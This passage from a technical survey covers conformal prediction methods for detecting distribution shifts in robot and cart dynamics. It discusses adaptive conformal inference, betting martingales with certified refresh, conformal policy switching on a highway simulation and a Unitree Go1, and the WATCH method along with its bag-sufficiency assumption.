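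The width of the region could also serve as an alarm. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) applies adaptive conformal inference to forecasts of AI agents' scores. After a new release of the coding tool Windsurf, the intervals widened by 35% within six hours, then narrowed again over 48 hours as the new scores became normal. They also widened at weekends, when there was less social media activity to score.

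Neither signal distinguishes a fault from a new policy. When a healthy cart starts to drive fast half the time, the level settles at 0.020 and the half-width at 0.38, almost the same as the worn cart's 0.019 and 0.39.

Neither has its own false-alarm guarantee, either. ACI's bound holds with or without a shift, so it doesn't determine how often a healthy cart's level will fall below a given limit. The manufacturer can add a per-episode guarantee by resetting the level at the start of each episode and calibrating the limit on the lowest level in each healthy episode, in the same way as for the largest score.

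*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) applies a similar idea to the dynamics model. One network estimates the robot's current dynamics, such as its motor characteristics, and a second uses this estimate to predict the next state. The detector compares both the estimate and the prediction error with their usual distributions, so a worn motor can raise an alarm even after the model has learned to predict its effects well.

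The third option is to give the alarm a separate, fixed calibration set, so that the agent can plan with an adaptive region while the alarm uses a fixed one. Only this option has a false-alarm guarantee, which comes from ordinary conformal prediction and requires the same exchangeability. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) combines adaptation with a fixed check by testing coverage against a fixed threshold and re-estimating the quantile when the test fails. The test compares many time intervals because shifts that go back and forth can cancel out in an average from a single starting point.

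If a fixed threshold becomes outdated, the operator needs a way to replace it without losing the guarantee. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, solve this for a question-answering service, but their rule needs only a record of misses. After each change to the system, the operator draws fresh calibration data and computes an allowance, an upper limit on the miss rate that holds with high confidence. With 100 calibration points and a nominal 90%, one of their allowances is 17.5%. A bettor then wagers that misses exceed the allowance:

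$$E_t = E_{t-1}\,\bigl(1+\lambda_t(\text{err}_t - b_t)\bigr),$$

where $b_t$ is the allowance and $\lambda_t$ the stake. The wealth $E_t$ carries over from one calibration to the next. If $\delta_e$ is the error budget for the bet and $\delta_{\text{cal}}$ the total budget for wrong allowances, an alarm at a wealth of $1/\delta_e$ has a probability of at most $\delta_e+\delta_{\text{cal}}$ of ever being false. With a total budget of 5%, all 210 replayed runs with a harmful shift raised an alarm within 5,000 questions, and none of the 222 others did.

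The allowance makes the alarm less sensitive to mild faults. On a slow cart with a 90% interval, a fault that reduces the velocity by 0.06 raises the exceedance rate to 16%. This is below 17.5%, so the wealth does not tend to grow. The guarantee also requires the miss rate to stay within the allowance given everything that has happened so far. The healthy cart with a hidden motor temperature violates this requirement during warm spells.

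### Switching policies on an adaptive threshold

*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* uses an adaptive threshold to decide how a robot should act. Its method adjusts the threshold directly, without a calibration set:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha).$$

If no score exceeds $B$, any stretch of steps has at most $(B+\eta)/\eta$ more exceedances than intended. With a step size $\eta$ of $B/10$, this limit is 11.

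The main test was a simulated highway with 50 other cars. A network predicts how close the nearest car will be three steps later, on a scale where larger numbers mean closer. If the prediction plus the threshold reaches a chosen limit, a cautious policy takes over from a fast one. The researchers trained the policies and the network at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second, then raised the maximum speed. Raising it is partly a dynamics shift, because a car travelling at 30 metres per second can now respond to a command to speed up. The table gives the average time until a collision or the 40-second limit, and the average speed in metres per second.

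| Policy | Maximum 30 | Maximum 40 | Maximum 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 33.6 s at 29.0 | 19.4 s at 35.1 | 13.3 s at 36.0 |
| Learned policy that receives the prediction | 32.7 s at 29.3 | 19.4 s at 34.5 | 20.3 s at 34.1 |
| Learned policy that also receives the threshold | 32.2 s at 29.4 | 25.0 s at 32.1 | 20.1 s at 34.0 |
| Switching between fast and cautious | 38.7 s at 24.2 | 37.8 s at 23.9 | 34.9 s at 25.3 |

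Switching avoided most collisions, partly because it slowed driving. To separate the two effects, the researchers varied the limit and compared methods at equal safety. The conformal switch was then faster than switches based on ensembles, other uncertainty estimates, or the prediction alone. Giving the threshold to a policy trained by reinforcement learning helped at a maximum of 40 but not at 50. The researchers suspect the policy never learned how to respond to large thresholds because it saw only small ones in training.

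They also used a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1, to test switching. Its tracking camera can lose track of its position when the robot moves too fast. A network predicted these failures, and the robot slowed down or sped up accordingly. Over three routes, with three runs each, the robot usually ended closer to its starting point with the threshold than without it, though it often took slightly longer. Coverage on the hardest route was above the 80% target. The network raised so many false warnings that the researchers added a hand-made rule to override some of them.

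These experiments are closed-loop because the robot's speed affects its later prediction errors. The guarantee limits how often the prediction is wrong, not how often the car crashes. A switch to the cautious policy is not evidence of a shift, because a nearby car can cause the switch on an ordinary road.

### WATCH: adapting to inputs, alarming on outcomes

An alarm for changed dynamics should adapt to a new policy but not to a fault. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a method with this aim for prediction models in general. The method tolerates mild changes in a model's inputs but raises an alarm when the outcome for a given input changes. For a dynamics model, the input is the state and action and the outcome is the next state, so the first change corresponds to a policy shift and the second to a dynamics shift.

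WATCH runs two conformal test martingales, the running bets described earlier:

1. The main martingale bets on p-values from the prediction errors. At first, all calibration points have equal weight.
2. A second martingale looks only at the inputs and bets on how far each one is from its nearest neighbours.
3. When the second martingale passes a threshold, a classifier starts to estimate how the inputs have changed. The main martingale then switches to weighted p-values, with the same kind of likelihood ratios that Mittal and Gupta use.
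4. WATCH raises an alarm when the main martingale passes its own threshold.

The null hypothesis of the weighted bet is that the distribution of the outcome given the input is unchanged and that the estimated weights correctly describe the change in the inputs. An alarm can mean that either part is false, and the second martingale helps identify which.

| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis by WATCH | Meaning for a cart |
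|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Mild change in inputs | New policy in familiar situations |
| High | High | Extreme change in inputs | New policy in situations with little calibration data |
| Low | High | Change in the outcome given the input | Dynamics shift |

The last row rarely applies to a cart for long. Each next state in a trajectory is part of the next input, so a worn bearing that lowers the cart's velocity also changes the inputs from the following step on. Both martingales can then grow, and WATCH would attribute a mechanical fault to a change in the inputs. Medical records, for example, don't have this problem, because one patient's outcome has no effect on the next patient's age.

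WATCH also responds to missing data by raising the alarm sooner, whereas another monitor might report the step as untested. If a new input has so much weight that its region is infinite, the algorithm deliberately makes the p-value too small. This is sensible for deciding when to retrain a model, but it means a mechanic can get an alarm from a healthy cart in unfamiliar territory without a single unusual prediction error. The false-alarm bound also no longer covers these steps.

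### The experiments

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on three tabular datasets, covering medical spending, bike rentals and superconductors, and on corrupted versions of two standard image datasets. In the medical data, they shifted the test sample towards younger and better-educated patients, whose spending is easier to predict. An ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm even though coverage had not fallen. The weighted martingale stayed low, and the weighted prediction intervals became narrower. On mildly corrupted images, weighting cut unnecessary alarms to about a third.

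The next test changed the outcomes for given inputs. The table gives the average number of data points before an alarm, with thresholds that allow a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The last column gives results for an earlier betting method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks only whether each outcome falls outside its weighted region.

| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Ordinary martingale | Tracking exceedances |
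|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

Weighting did not change the delay here. The large gain over tracking exceedances probably comes in part from the p-values, which also reflect how unusual each error is. The competing method also requires setting aside extra data.

The test points in these experiments all came from fixed datasets rather than a closed loop, so no prediction or alarm affected later test points. Monitoring AI agents is named as future work.

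### Bag sufficiency and trajectories

The false-alarm bound requires independent p-values. The first four versions of the paper claimed that correct weights were enough to ensure this for any distribution of the data. The fifth version withdraws the claim and adds an assumption called bag sufficiency. (Prinster and colleagues credit a review with the AI model Claude Opus 5 for leading them to the gap.) A bag is a collection without an order, and the assumption is

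$$Z_t \perp (Z_1,\dots,Z_{t-1}) \;\big|\; \{Z_1,\dots,Z_{t-1}\},$$

where $Z_t$ is the observation at step $t$. In words, the next observation may depend on which values have occurred, but not on their order.

The counterexample needs only three coin flips. The first two are fair. The third is always 1 after the sequence 0, 1, always 0 after 1, 0, and fair otherwise. Even with perfect weights, where each p-value is uniform on its own, the second p-value carries information about the order of the first two flips and therefore about the third p-value. When the second p-value is below 0.5, the third averages 5/12 instead of 1/2. A bettor who then bets on the third p-value with the function $1.5-p$ gains 8.3% on average, although nothing has changed, so Ville's inequality no longer limits false alarms.

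Trajectories generally fail this condition when states can repeat. Suppose the monitor records only whether the cart is slow or fast, and the bag contains one transition from slow to fast and one from fast to slow. The cart is back in the state where it started, but that state could be either slow or fast, so the bag doesn't determine where the next transition starts.

With exact velocities, the condition holds trivially. Each transition starts where the previous one ended, so the order can be recovered from the unordered bag of transitions, and there is nothing more to learn about it. However, this makes the correct weights useless. Only one transition can have come last, so it gets all the weight, and the p-value is just the random number the method uses to break ties. WATCH instead uses likelihood ratios that are correct for independent observations, but the steps of a trajectory are dependent.

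Whole episodes are a better fit because they satisfy bag sufficiency if they are independent, but their weights have the enormous variance described in the previous section. If an agent keeps learning by retraining from scratch on all past episodes in random order, only the bag matters, but if it updates its policy after each episode, the order can matter too. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that likelihood ratios for single samples don't explicitly account for this kind of feedback.

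Even with independent data, the p-values from the implemented version of WATCH may stop being independent once it starts to adapt, because it then freezes the calibration set to save computation. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem then applies directly only to the first adapted step. To restore the guarantee, an operator would need a new calibration set for every test point, or one so large that its scores match the true distribution.

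A good dynamics model can avoid most of these problems. If the model is correct, the cart's errors divided by the true noise scale are independent even within one closed-loop drive, so they satisfy bag sufficiency under any policy and the martingale needs no weights. This independence fails if the motor's temperature affects the cart's motion but is hidden from the model.
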